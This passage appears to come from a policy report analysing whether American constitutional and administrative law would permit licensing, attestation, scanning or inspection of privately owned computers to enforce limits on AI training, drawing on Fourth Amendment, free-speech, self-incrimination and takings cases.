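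While a lobster boat is under way, Maine's tracker transmits its position about twice as often as the phones in *Chatrie* did. Maine conceded that this tracking was a search, and the lobstermen conceded that theirs is a closely regulated industry. Frank Thompson, the only lobsterman who appealed, later tried to withdraw the lobstermen's concession, but the First Circuit would not let him. The ruling therefore leaves open whether lobster fishing is a closely regulated industry, but it shows how *Burger*'s three conditions might apply to continuous electronic monitoring.

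Thompson argued that after *Patel* Maine had to prove that it needed this particular kind of tracking. He pointed out that it could have used a less frequent signal or tracked boats only while they were fishing for lobster in federal waters. The First Circuit answered that the condition concerns the need to search without warrants, and that the method only has to serve the government's purpose reasonably. It wrote that precedent had "not concerned itself with the necessity of ping rates". On the condition about limits, the automatic tracker helped Maine because it leaves no official with discretion to abuse, but hurt Maine because it searches for as long as the boat is in the water. The court accepted this constant tracking because lobstermen may haul their traps at almost any hour, and because the devices "do not record and report everything done aboard the vessel".

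*Mexican Gulf* reached the opposite result, but it is weaker precedent against monitoring than that result suggests, because the Fifth Circuit relied on other grounds than the Fourth Amendment. It held that the fisheries statute did not authorise the trackers and that the agency had not dealt properly with objections to the rule. The judges did have serious Fourth Amendment concerns. They were troubled that the devices tracked owners who were using their boats privately, and they doubted that a history of regulating commercial fishing made charter trips a closely regulated business.

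*Naperville* matters most for home computers because it is the only one of the four about private homes. The city of Naperville, Illinois, owns its electricity utility and replaced meters that produced one total a month with meters that recorded about 2,900 readings a month. Many appliances have a recognisable pattern of power use, so the readings can show when people are at home and what they are doing. The Seventh Circuit held that collecting them was a search. It also held that residents did not consent to share this information by buying electricity from the only supplier. The same reasoning would apply to buying a computer if every model had to report.

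The court nevertheless found the search reasonable, without relying on the closely regulated industry exception or requiring precompliance review. Utility staff collected the readings, nobody entered a home, and the city wanted to prevent power cuts and reduce costs. City policy also barred the utility from giving a customer's data to the police without a warrant or court order. The judges added that they might decide differently if a city took readings more often or made them easier for the police to obtain.

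### The Supreme Court petition in *Thompson*

Thompson asked the Supreme Court to review his case, No. 25-1105. The Pacific Legal Foundation, a public-interest law firm, filed the *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* for him in March 2026. It stressed that he also uses his boat for family trips and rescues, and once took his daughter-in-law to the mainland in it to give birth. The foundation argued that placing a tracker on the boat was a trespass, and that courts should consider the trespass when deciding whether a search is reasonable, not only when deciding whether one occurred. Its *Petitioner's Reply Brief* argued that two other appeals courts had done so and that regulators would otherwise extend continuous tracking to farms, pharmacies and other trades. The Cato Institute similarly warned in *Thompson v. Wilson* that any agency could copy Maine's method.

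The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Brief in Opposition* replied that trespass matters only to whether a search occurred, and that Burger's conditions decide whether the search was reasonable. Maine had already conceded that there was a search. It also argued that Thompson had not raised trespass in the First Circuit, where neither of his briefs used the word, and that the other appeals courts had ruled on different facts. It noted that officials have been able to board vessels without suspicion since the First Congress.

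Maine initially waived its right to respond, but the U.S. Supreme Court's docket shows that the Court requested a response on 3 June, which usually means that at least one justice was interested. The Court rejected the petition on 5 October 2026, leaving the state free to track about 1,200 lobstermen, according to ABC News' *Supreme Court declines to hear case of a lobster fisherman who opposes boat tracking* (2026). A refusal to hear a case sets no precedent. However, the justices could have told the First Circuit to reconsider *Thompson* in light of *Chatrie*, which had come out in June. They did not, which is a slight sign that they do not think *Chatrie* changes the rules for regulated trades.

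### Special needs and checkpoints

The special needs cases also cover people outside regulated trades. They became important for large-scale testing with *Skinner*, a 1989 case about railway crews. Regulators had linked alcohol or drugs to at least 21 significant train accidents that killed 25 people between 1972 and 1983. The Supreme Court allowed blood and urine tests after accidents without requiring suspicion of any individual. It reasoned that the government wanted to prevent crashes, that evidence could disappear from the body during the wait for a warrant, and that railway workers already expected health and fitness rules.

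On the same day, in *National Treasury Employees Union v. Von Raab*, the Court approved drug tests for customs officers who sought jobs that involved intercepting drugs or carrying a gun. The Customs Service had little evidence of drug use among its employees, since only five of 3,600 had tested positive. The Court thought prevention justified the tests anyway and compared them to airport screening. Since 1973, screeners had checked more than 9.5 billion passengers and found about 42,000 firearms, or roughly one for every 226,000 people. That comparison would help a government defend computer monitoring even if it almost never detected wrongdoing.

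The government has to show a real danger. In *Chandler v. Miller* (1997), the Court voted eight to one to strike down a Georgia law that required candidates for high state office to pass a drug test. Georgia had no evidence of drug use among its officials, and candidates could choose the test date, so a drug user could abstain beforehand. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that the need for testing must be substantial and that the state had shown only a hypothetical risk.

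Computer monitoring faces two problems under *Chandler*. Judges would have to decide how far to trust official predictions of a catastrophe that has never happened, and they would ask whether the monitoring would catch anyone. If a capable person could evade it by disconnecting a machine from the internet or faking its reports, the government would be watching mainly people who had no intention of breaking the law. *Von Raab* shows that the Court does not always require past harm, but the customs officers in that case worked near smugglers who might bribe them. An ordinary computer owner has no such connection to the danger.

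The purpose of stopping people without suspicion can matter more than how many offenders the stops catch. In *Michigan Department of State Police v. Sitz* (1990), police stopped 126 cars at a sobriety checkpoint, for about 25 seconds each, and arrested two drivers (1.6 per cent) for drunkenness. The Court upheld the checkpoint and left the choice between reasonable methods to elected officials and the police. In *City of Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000), police looking for drugs stopped 1,161 cars and arrested 104 people (9 per cent), about half of them for drug offences. The Court held the Indianapolis checkpoints unlawful despite the higher arrest rate because their main purpose was ordinary crime control, whereas the Michigan checkpoint was meant to remove drunk drivers who were an immediate danger to others on the road.

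In *Edmond*, Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that the Fourth Amendment would almost certainly allow a suitably designed roadblock to prevent an imminent terrorist attack or catch a dangerous criminal fleeing along a particular route. Defenders of emergency monitoring would certainly cite this remark. It does not bind later courts, because Indianapolis faced no such emergency, but few judges would ignore it. O'Connor was describing a temporary measure aimed at a specific threat, so her remark alone would not be enough to support a law that monitored every home computer indefinitely.

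In *MacWade v. Kelly* (2006), the Second Circuit upheld searches without suspicion of bags carried into the New York subway. Police began the searches after the London bombings of July 2005, selecting people at a fixed interval so that officers could not pick whom they liked. The court did not require evidence of an imminent attack on New York, because bombers had already attacked subways elsewhere, and it did not closely examine how well the programme worked. But it relied on several limits. Officers could look only where a bomb might fit, and could not read documents or deliberately look for other illegal items. Anyone who objected could leave without being searched.

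Another appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit, was less willing to defer in *Bourgeois v. Peters* (2004). The city of Columbus, Georgia, wanted to pass thousands of people through metal detectors before an annual protest outside a military base, citing the national terrorism alert level and some past disorder. The court held that a general fear of terrorism after September 2001 was not enough to justify the searches. A government that relied on *MacWade* to monitor computers would therefore need evidence about AI training at home in particular, because evidence that AI in general is dangerous might not be enough.

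### Monitoring for a crime

A ban would probably make forbidden training a crime, which seems to count against monitoring under *Edmond* but would not by itself make monitoring unreasonable. Drunk driving and subway bombing are also crimes, yet the Supreme Court in *Sitz* and the Second Circuit in *MacWade* accepted searches intended to stop them. In *Burger*, the Supreme Court said that a state may address the same problem with both regulations and criminal law, and it saw no difficulty in police officers carrying out the inspections.

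*Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001) is the government's main obstacle. A public hospital in South Carolina tested pregnant patients for cocaine and reported positive results to the police, though the patients had not consented to that use of the tests. Local police and prosecutors had helped write the policy, including its rules for preserving evidence. The hospital said it wanted to get women into treatment. The Supreme Court accepted that this might be the ultimate goal but held that the immediate goal was to gather evidence for the police, and refused to apply the special needs doctrine.

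The agency's first response to a report would therefore matter a great deal. If a computer reported that its owner had disabled the compute limit, and the agency ordered a repair or had the machine stopped, the agency's lawyers could compare this with taking a drunk driver off the road. If the same report went straight to federal prosecutors, the programme would look like the one in *Ferguson*, even if everyone involved wanted to prevent a catastrophe. Regularly sharing reports with prosecutors at a later stage could also weaken the agency's position, because the Court in *Skinner* left open whether routine use of the test results in prosecutions would suggest that the safety purpose was a pretext.

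Barring prosecutors from using the reports would greatly strengthen the special needs argument but weaken the ban. An agency that suspected dangerous training would presumably want to search the home, and the report might be its only ground for a warrant. A court would have to decide whether such warrants were an occasional by-product of safety monitoring or the programme's real purpose.

### Whether computer ownership can become a regulated trade

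A legislature might try to avoid these problems by declaring computing a closely regulated activity and requiring every owner to hold a licence. It could then argue that Burger's looser rules apply to all four measures. The Court's reasoning about privacy makes this difficult. A junkyard owner chooses a business in which inspectors are common, but a household that owns a computer has not entered a trade, and most people need one for ordinary work, schooling and banking.

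Cars are the best comparison for computers. States register cars, license their drivers, require insurance and often inspect their brakes, and cars kill tens of thousands of Americans a year. Yet the Sixth Circuit refused to apply the exception for closely regulated businesses in *Taylor v. City of Saginaw* (2021), where a Michigan city defended chalking parked cars' tyres. The exception "applies to industries, not objects", according to the decision as quoted by the Pacific Legal Foundation. The same objection would apply to a law about computers, however many rules the legislature added. If regulation alone could remove an owner's expectation of privacy, any legislature could escape the Fourth Amendment by regulating an activity heavily enough, which is close to what the Court feared in *Patel*.

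Chip factories and large computer retailers are commercial premises, not homes, and a legislature could plausibly treat advanced AI chips as dangerous goods. Inspectors could then check that new computers left the factory with a working compute limit. These inspections would not detect or stop owners who disabled the limit later, but they would not require searching anyone's home.

### Applying the exceptions to the four measures

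*Owner licensing* has a good chance of surviving, at least for companies. A legislature could require holders of large numbers of AI chips to keep records, report transfers and accept regular visits, which would make the trade thoroughly regulated. It could also show more danger than Los Angeles could for hotels, if judges accepted the risks of advanced AI. The weakest point of licensing would be its short history, because AI chips have been seriously regulated only since the United States restricted their export in 2022. However, a law does not have to be old to survive. New York's law on car dismantlers was fairly new when the Court decided *Burger* in 1987, and the Court relied partly on the much longer regulation of junk and second-hand dealers. A government could similarly cite its control of other equipment that can help people make dangerous weapons.

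The inspection rules would have to be narrow. Inspectors could count chips, read serial numbers and check meters without seeing customers' data or models. After *Thompson*, a requirement that licensed chips continuously report their location or total computation might also be upheld, because the First Circuit did not demand the least intrusive method. Courts in other circuits do not have to follow that ruling, and the First Circuit left open whether *Patel* had changed the test for regulated industries.

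It is harder to say which rule applies to a licence holder who keeps the chips at home. In *Rush v. Obledo* (1985), the Ninth Circuit considered California's inspections of day-care businesses in private houses. It accepted that day care is closely regulated, but allowed inspectors in only while the business was operating and only into the parts of the house that the children used. A similar rule for chips would let an inspector enter the garage where they run but not the bedrooms. The limit on hours would be harder to apply because chips can run all night.

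A hobbyist who owns the chips might not be in a trade. The agency's safest course would be to ask for an appointment and, if the owner refused, obtain the kind of area warrant described in *Camara*. Federal gun law offers a less intrusive model, under which a licensed collector of old firearms may have the annual inspection of his records and collection at a government office instead of at home.

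The exception for regulated trades would not cover *status attestation*, but the government could make a serious argument based on *Naperville*. Like status attestation, smart meters report from inside every home, and their readings reveal more about daily life than a statement that a compute limit is active. A monthly attestation would also be much less frequent than a meter reading every 15 minutes. An agency would address many of the concerns in that case if it received no content, used the reports only to get disabled limits repaired, and did not share the reports with the police.

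Naperville's utility, however, needed information about electricity use to provide electricity. An attestation report would give the owner no service, and its only purpose would be to find people who had broken a rule. The scale of the monitoring might also trouble a court. In 2019, a federal judge in New York blocked a city law that would have made Airbnb and similar companies hand over data about their hosts every month, partly because the city wanted so many records without suspicion or a narrower justification. In response, the government could cite *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), in which the Supreme Court upheld rules that made banks report large cash transactions. But those reports covered unusual transactions by bank customers, while attestation would cover every owner all the time.

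Precompliance review would make the measure easier to defend. An owner who objected could stop the reports and receive a notice, and would face a penalty only after losing before an administrative judge. This would be practical if few people objected. But it would give someone training a forbidden system extra weeks, so the agency would probably want power to act faster when it had evidence of danger. Attestation might survive a legal challenge if it included this review, required only infrequent reports and carried civil consequences, though neither side could be confident. It would probably fail if prosecutors routinely received the reports.

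*Workload scanning* would probably fail even with precompliance review. The trackers in *Thompson* and the meters in *Naperville* collected one narrow kind of information, whereas a scanner must examine everything a computer runs. The government could cite the subway searches in *MacWade* and argue that its software, like the officers, would ignore everything except the danger it was looking for. But a scanner would run continuously inside the home, and the owner could avoid it only by giving up computers, whereas a bag search lasts a few seconds and the passenger can refuse it by leaving the station. The scanner's reports would also cast suspicion on particular people, and an agency could hardly resolve that suspicion without a further search.

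A general programme of compulsory inspection without a warrant would almost certainly be unreasonable. The Supreme Court has allowed the government much more freedom with trains, roads and businesses than with homes. Its exceptions for homes mainly concern people with a special status. In *Griffin v. Wisconsin* (1987), for example, it let probation officers search a probationer's home without a warrant when they had reasonable grounds. An ordinary computer owner has no such status, and reading a computer's files would reveal far more than the housing inspection in *Camara*.

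Area warrants might make a much smaller programme reasonable. A judge could authorise inspectors to check the chips and firmware of computers in a district, on a published schedule, without opening any files. The government would still have to show that it was enforcing a safety rule and not collecting evidence for prosecutions, and that a less intrusive method would not work. If remote attestation could establish the same facts, home visits would be hard to justify. An agency that also wanted to read files would probably have to meet a higher standard than the low one in *Camara*, which the Court based on the impersonal nature of housing inspections.

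An emergency could make monitoring without suspicion reasonable for a short time. Suppose officials had good evidence that someone in an apartment building was hours from finishing a dangerous training run, but did not know which apartment. O'Connor's remark in *Edmond* would support a brief check of the building's computers for that run, especially if there was no time to get a warrant. But the government would be extending a remark about cars on public roads to people's homes, and it would have to explain why it could not cut the building's power instead.

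## Checking the other American limits: speech, self-incrimination, property and agency power

A monitoring law that satisfied the Fourth Amendment could still fail on other grounds. The First Amendment protects speech, and some courts treat computer code as speech. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from making people testify against themselves and requires it to pay for property it takes. An agency also needs authority from Congress, and if it lacks that authority, a court can rule against it without considering any of these rights.

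### Code and research as speech

In the 1990s, American export rules treated strong encryption software as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, needed a licence to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel held that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, can express ideas much as equations do. The court later agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion, as Lu notes, so it is not precedent. The Sixth Circuit reached a similar conclusion in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), about a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs online, and that ruling stands. But that court added that judges should consider what code does when it runs.

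That qualification has helped governments a good deal. Courts have since upheld limits on software that breaks copy protection and a rule that made sellers of automated trading software register with a regulator. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) conclude from such cases that courts will usually accept a rule aimed at what software does, whether or not they call the software speech.

*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025) offers a preliminary analysis of two policies, a licensing system for AI models and the classification of AI research as secret. According to the paper, the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because engineers read, teach and discuss them. It probably does not protect a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, because people do not use them to exchange ideas. An opponent could reply that a language model's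 whole function is to produce language, so a court cannot neatly separate the working parts from the expressive ones.

A compute limit in a home computer would restrict hardware regardless of the ideas the owner wanted to express, so judges would probably treat it as *content-neutral*. The government would then have to show that the limit substantially serves an important interest and leaves people other ways to communicate. Owners could cite *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), in which the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on newspapers' paper and ink. However, that tax fell only on the press, whereas a compute limit would apply to everyone. The owners' argument would be stronger if the limit kept shrinking, because a rule that at first stopped only enormous training runs might eventually stop an artist from training a small image model.

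#### Licensing and secrecy

A law that makes people get permission before speaking is a prior restraint, which courts distrust more than punishment afterwards. Mark and Scher nevertheless think a licensing system for AI could survive if it included the safeguards the Supreme Court required for film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) and related cases. The agency would need clear standards and quick decisions. Applicants would need access to a court, where the government would have to justify a refusal. If a court saw the system as content-neutral, these safeguards might be unnecessary.

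That argument is weakest for safety tests. A regulator who checks whether a model will give instructions for making a biological weapon is judging the content of text, so a court might apply *strict scrutiny*, which would require the government to show that the rule was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Mark and Scher think it could sometimes do so, partly because the Supreme Court has accepted speech restrictions meant to prevent terrorism. Owner licensing avoids most of this problem as long as the licence depends on how many chips someone holds and how securely, not on what their models output.

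Mark and Scher are less confident about classifying research. If the government asked a court to stop someone from publishing, it would be seeking the kind of order the Supreme Court refused in the Pentagon Papers case, *New York Times v. United States* (1971). The usual test, from Justice Potter Stewart's opinion in that case, is whether publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". The government has a precedent in *United States v. Progressive* (1979), in which a federal judge in Wisconsin stopped a magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. But the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court ruled on the order.

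The judge in *Progressive* was also dealing with a weapon whose effects everyone knew. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated comparable destruction by AI, and that no clear precedent allows a prior restraint based on a speculative risk, even an existential one. They suggest modelling a classification law on the Atomic Energy Act, which makes information about nuclear weapon design secret from the moment anyone creates it, even in a university. They acknowledge that such a law would be hard to enforce against AI researchers, who can do and share forbidden work on personal computers.

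MIRI's draft agreement relies on research restrictions to avoid monitoring homes. American courts might strike down those restrictions, which would increase the pressure to monitor homes.

### Compelled reports and compelled code

The First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak. Mandatory reports are literally compelled speech, but courts usually judge commercial disclosures leniently. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court upheld an Ohio rule requiring lawyers who advertised "no fee unless you win" to mention that losing clients might still owe court costs. Courts now generally ask whether the information is purely factual and uncontroversial, and whether the duty to disclose it is unjustified or unduly burdensome.

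Lu thinks cloud companies could be made to report customers' names, payment details and the amount of computing they used, because the companies already collect these facts. She is more doubtful about making them judge whether a customer's model could help with malicious activity, because that is an opinion about a program they may be unable to inspect. The Ninth Circuit made a similar distinction in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), when it blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined categories such as hate speech.

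Status attestation is on the safe side of this line because it reports facts, such as the firmware version and whether a compute limit is active. *Zauderer* concerned businesses, but individuals also have to give the government facts on tax and census forms. In *United States v. Sindel* (1995), the Eighth Circuit rejected a lawyer's free-speech objection to a tax form that required him to name clients who paid large sums in cash. Workload scanning is harder to defend, because a report of "suspected AI training" is closer to a judgement than to a statement of fact.

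Lu argues, more ambitiously, that a law requiring cloud companies to build decryption tools would compel speech. In her view, a company's encryption expresses its position on privacy, which it also advertises to customers, and a compulsory back door would force it to write code that contradicts that position. She would apply strict scrutiny, and she thinks a back door into every account would probably fail because few customers are training dangerous models and those who are could add their own encryption. Apple objected partly on free-speech grounds in 2016, when a federal judge ordered it to write code that would help the FBI get past the security of an iPhone used by a mass shooter. The FBI got into the phone another way, and no court settled the matter.

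Courts may not go that far. Lu cites critics who reply that code expresses nothing if it merely makes a machine work. If every design choice that matched a company's advertising were speech, a carmaker that promoted speed could challenge a compulsory speed limiter. Since 1994, Congress has also required telephone companies to build networks that police can tap with legal authority. Apple could publicly denounce a rule while obeying it, so customers would be less likely to mistake the code for Apple's opinion.

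Even if Lu is right, her argument barely applies to a chip that counts operations, since such a chip need not weaken encryption or read anyone's files. It applies better to workload scanning, which would require a company that promises private computing to write software that examines its customers' work.

### Declaring illegal chips

A government that wanted to find existing AI chips might order everyone who had them to register. Whether it could punish people for refusing would depend largely on whether the chips were already illegal.

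The government's best precedent is *Shapiro v. United States* (1948). Wartime price controls required William Shapiro, a fruit and vegetable wholesaler, to keep records of his sales. Officials demanded the records and used them to prosecute him for making customers buy unwanted goods along with scarce ones. The Supreme Court held, 5–4, that the privilege against self-incrimination does not cover records that a valid regulation requires a business to keep.

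The Court limited this rule twenty years later. Federal law taxed professional gamblers and made them register. Almost every state treated their business as a crime, and the tax authorities passed their names to prosecutors. In *Marchetti v. United States* (1968), the Court held that a gambler who invoked the privilege could not be punished for failing to register. It distinguished *Shapiro* because Marchetti was not handing over ordinary business records, the information had no public character, and the law singled out people already suspected of crime.

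On the same day, the Court decided *Haynes v. United States*, about a man with an unregistered sawn-off shotgun. The registration law applied mainly to weapons that people had made or acquired unlawfully, so registering one was close to a confession. The Court held that Haynes could not be convicted of failing to register the gun or of possessing it unregistered.

A chip law could resemble either line of cases. If Congress required a licence to own more than 16 H100-equivalents and made licensed owners record purchases and transfers, those records would be much like Shapiro's, at least for businesses. Companies cannot claim the privilege against self-incrimination, because it belongs only to individuals. But if Congress first banned private clusters and then ordered their owners to declare them, an individual owner could refuse under *Haynes*. This would be perverse, because the government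 could punish a law-abiding hobbyist for forgetting to file the form but could not punish the owner of an illegal cluster for refusing to file it. It could still prosecute that owner for having the cluster if it found the chips some other way.

Congress fixed the gun law soon after *Haynes*. It put the duty to register on those who lawfully make, import or transfer such weapons, and barred prosecutors from using the information to prosecute the person who supplied it for offences committed earlier or at the same time. The Supreme Court upheld the new version in *United States v. Freed* (1971). A chip law could follow that model and also give owners time to sell or surrender excess chips before the ban took effect. The government would lose some prosecutions by restricting use of the information, but would strengthen its special needs argument under the Fourth Amendment.

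Status attestation is less of a problem. The privilege covers only *testimonial* evidence, which communicates the contents of a person's mind. In *Schmerber v. California* (1966), the Supreme Court allowed police to have a doctor take a drunk-driving suspect's blood because the sample was physical evidence, even though it incriminated him. A report that a chip generates and signs without the owner's involvement seems more like a blood sample than a confession. That would change if the owner had to type a monthly statement that the machine had trained no forbidden model.

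#### Passwords

Inspectors who found a computer encrypted might order its owner to unlock it. American courts disagree about whether the government can compel this, even in ordinary criminal cases where police have a warrant. Unlocking a device shows that the person knows the password and controls the machine, so many judges consider it testimonial. The dispute is mostly about an exception called the foregone conclusion doctrine, which comes from *Fisher v. United States* (1976) and lets the government compel an act if it already knows everything the act would reveal.

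The highest courts of Massachusetts, New Jersey and Illinois have allowed compelled unlocking when the state can show that the suspect knows the password. The Eleventh Circuit and Indiana's Supreme Court have applied a stricter test that considers what the government already knows about the files. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court refused in 2019 to apply the foregone-conclusion exception to passwords at all, and Utah's refused in 2023 to apply it to a demand that a suspect say his passcode. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to review the New Jersey ruling in 2021. Federal appeals courts have also split over fingerprints. The Ninth Circuit held in *United States v. Payne* (2024) that police could use a man's thumb to unlock his phone, while the D.C. Circuit held in *United States v. Brown* (2025) that a compelled thumbprint was testimonial.

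The difference would matter a lot for compulsory inspection. An inspector who searches computers without suspicion does not know which files they contain, so the approach of the Eleventh Circuit and Indiana would protect almost every owner. Under the approach of Massachusetts and New Jersey, the state would only have to prove that people know the passwords to computers they use every day. An agency could avoid the issue by reading an attestation chip that works without a password, but it would learn nothing about the files.

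### Chips, firmware and the taking of property

The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. Most rules that merely restrict how people use property are not takings, but a physical occupation of property is a taking, however small.

New York law required landlords to let cable television companies install equipment on their buildings. Jean Loretto bought a block of flats in Manhattan and found a cable and two boxes on the roof, which together filled about an eighth of a cubic foot. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter Manhattan CATV Corp.* (1982), the Supreme Court held that this permanent occupation was a taking, no matter how useful the cable was to the public. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court applied the rule on physical takings to raisins, making clear that it also protects movable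 goods, which would include computers.

A monitoring chip would be smaller than the boxes in *Loretto*, but its size would not defeat a takings claim. The claim might fail, though, if the computer's owner also owned the chip. The cable company owned the boxes in *Loretto*, and the Court said that a law requiring landlords to install their own equipment, such as smoke detectors, would be a different matter. Someone who bought a computer with an attestation chip would own the chip too. Governments have long required manufacturers to fit safety equipment, including seat belts, and courts do not treat the equipment as an occupation of the buyer's car. A device that the agency owned and bolted into people's existing computers would be much closer to *Loretto*.

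Firmware is harder to fit into these categories. It takes up storage and uses a little electricity, but it replaces one set of instructions with another and displaces nothing tangible. California's Supreme Court considered a related problem under state trespass law, not takings law, in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). It held that a former employee's mass emails to Intel staff were not a trespass to the company's computers because they neither damaged the machines nor impaired how they worked. That reasoning leaves room for a claim if compulsory firmware slowed a computer down or disabled part of it.

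An owner might do better to argue that the agency had taken a right to enter the machine. *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) concerned a California rule that allowed union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The Supreme Court held, 6–3, that this was a taking even though the access was intermittent, reasoning that the right to keep people out is a basic part of owning property. A law requiring computers to accept queries from officials at any time would arguably create a similar right of access.

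Chief Justice John Roberts wrote in *Cedar Point* that ordinary health and safety inspections would generally not be takings. The government can make access a condition of a permit if the condition is closely related to the risk and roughly proportionate to it. That rule would fit the licensing of large AI clusters, but it is less clear that it would fit attestation, because the Court in *Horne* refused to treat permission to sell produce as a special benefit for which the government could demand property in return. Using an ordinary computer seems at least as basic a freedom. The government could still rely on Roberts's exception for reasonable searches, but it would first have to win the Fourth Amendment argument.

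A takings claim is also unlikely to stop a programme. As long as owners can sue for compensation, courts normally let the government proceed and pay, as the Supreme Court reaffirmed in *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019). The payment for an unobtrusive chip might be trivial, since New York had set the usual compensation for a cable like the one in *Loretto* at one dollar. Confiscating a cluster of AI chips would cost the government far more. A rule that let owners keep their chips but limited what they could run would fall under a looser test, which owners often lose. That test weighs the owner's financial loss, their reasonable expectations when they invested, and the nature of the government's action.

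### Clear authority from Congress

A president might try to order monitoring under an existing law rather than wait for a new one. The main obstacle is the *major questions doctrine*, under which courts expect an agency to show clear authorisation from Congress for a decision of great economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Environmental Protection Agency had tried to shift electricity generation from coal towards gas and renewables under its power to set the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants. The Supreme Court held that this general phrase did not clearly authorise an attempt to restructure the country's energy supply.

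A plan to put government reporting software on every American computer would surely raise a major question too. Mark and Scher found no existing agency with the power to regulate AI capabilities in general. The Biden administration based the AI reporting rules in its 2023 order on the Defense Production Act, which lets a president secure supplies for national defence and collect some information from industry. Nobody challenged the order in court before President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Mark and Scher think a generous reading of the Act might cover reports of large training runs by cloud companies, but they doubt that it would support broader restrictions. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's own reading of an unclear statute.

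Emergency powers look more promising for a president, though less so after the U.S. Supreme Court's 2026 tariff ruling. Trump had imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president "regulate" imports during a declared emergency. On 20 February 2026, six justices held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) that the Act does not authorise tariffs. As the law firm Venable (2026) explains, the majority agreed that a power to regulate importation does not include a power to tax.

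The six justices disagreed about why. Roberts relied partly on the major questions doctrine, but only Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined those parts of his opinion, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026). Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson reached the same result through ordinary statutory interpretation. Only three justices therefore supported Roberts's statement, quoted in Reason (2026), that there is "no exception to the major questions doctrine for emergency statutes", so it does not bind lower courts. In the same part of his opinion, Roberts rejected an exception for foreign affairs, which a president might otherwise invoke by presenting monitoring as a way to carry out an international agreement.

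The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) would be a poor basis for monitoring home computers. It lets a president "investigate" as well as regulate, but it deals with transactions and property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. It might cover a foreign customer who rents American chips, as the Commerce Department proposed in 2024, but it does not obviously cover an American's laptop. The government would also have to persuade two groups of Supreme Court justices, one that looks for a clear statement from Congress and another that asks whether the ordinary meaning of the Act's words covers such monitoring.

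Congress could solve the problem by passing a law that specifically allows the agency to require reports from privately owned computers. The law would need to say what the reports may contain and when officials may inspect. It would also need to say whether the agency may lower the compute limit as algorithms improve, and by what standard, because Congress must give an agency an intelligible principle to follow.

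The agency might still be too slow. Mark and Scher describe a White House review of up to 90 days before an agency proposes a major rule, then 30 to 60 days or more for public comment, and then a second review of up to 90 days. The Paperwork Reduction Act requires a separate approval process when an agency asks ten or more people the same questions, which status attestation would do on a very large scale. Mark and Scher say that process takes up to 208 days, although the stages they list add up to 268. If the safe limit kept shrinking, a new rule could be out of date soon after it took effect.

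An agency can skip public comment if it has "good cause". A federal appeals court accepted this justification in 2004 for rules that let the government revoke foreign pilots' licences on security grounds, but in 2022 a judge struck down the federal mask mandate for transport partly because health officials had not justified skipping comment. Mark and Scher recommend that Congress write the exemptions into the law itself.

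### State rights to compute

Some state legislators want to make such rules harder to pass. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) states that the rights to property and free expression in Montana's constitution include a fundamental right to own and use computational resources. Any government action that restricts owning or using them for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The definition covers hardware, software, algorithms, networks and cryptography, so it includes home computers. The governor signed the Act on 16 April 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *Senate Bill 212*.

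The Act's protection has gaps. It applies to measures that restrict the common or intended use of a computer, and the state could argue that an attestation report restricts nothing. A built-in compute limit would be easier to challenge. The state could also argue from the words "for lawful purposes" that once it bans a kind of AI training, the Act no longer protects that training, though on that reading the Act would never limit what the state could ban. And because the Act is an ordinary statute, a later legislature can repeal it.

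Other states have so far moved slowly. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts model bills for state legislators, offers a template, the *Right to Compute Act*, that is almost identical to Montana's main provisions. Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* records that New Hampshire's version did not become law and that legislators sent it for further study. That bill would have mattered more for monitoring because it also relied on the state constitution's right to privacy, according to the New Hampshire Liberty Alliance's *HB1124 (2026) Compare Changes*. An Ohio House committee approved an amended bill on 10 June 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act*, but the full House had not passed it by August. South Carolina's bill was still in committee in March.

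None of these laws could block a valid federal scheme. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, federal law prevails over conflicting state law, including state constitutions. Montana's Act binds only state and local government, and it provides that nothing in it pre-empts federal law. A Montana resident who objected to federal attestation would have to rely on the federal Constitution.

A state could still refuse to help. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not order local sheriffs to run background checks on handgun buyers. Congress likewise could not make Montana's police inspect computers or its agencies run a chip registry. A state's refusal would hardly affect status attestation, since the reports would go straight to a federal agency, but compulsory inspection there would need a large federal workforce.

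## Applying Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights

American courts often decide a monitoring case by asking whether there was a search. The European Court of Human Rights usually decides quickly whether there was an interference with a right, and spends most of its judgment on the government's reasons. This approach follows from the structure of Article 8. The first paragraph establishes the right to respect for private and family life, home and correspondence. The second sets out when a state may interfere and lists the permitted purposes, which include national security, public safety, preventing crime and protecting other people's rights.

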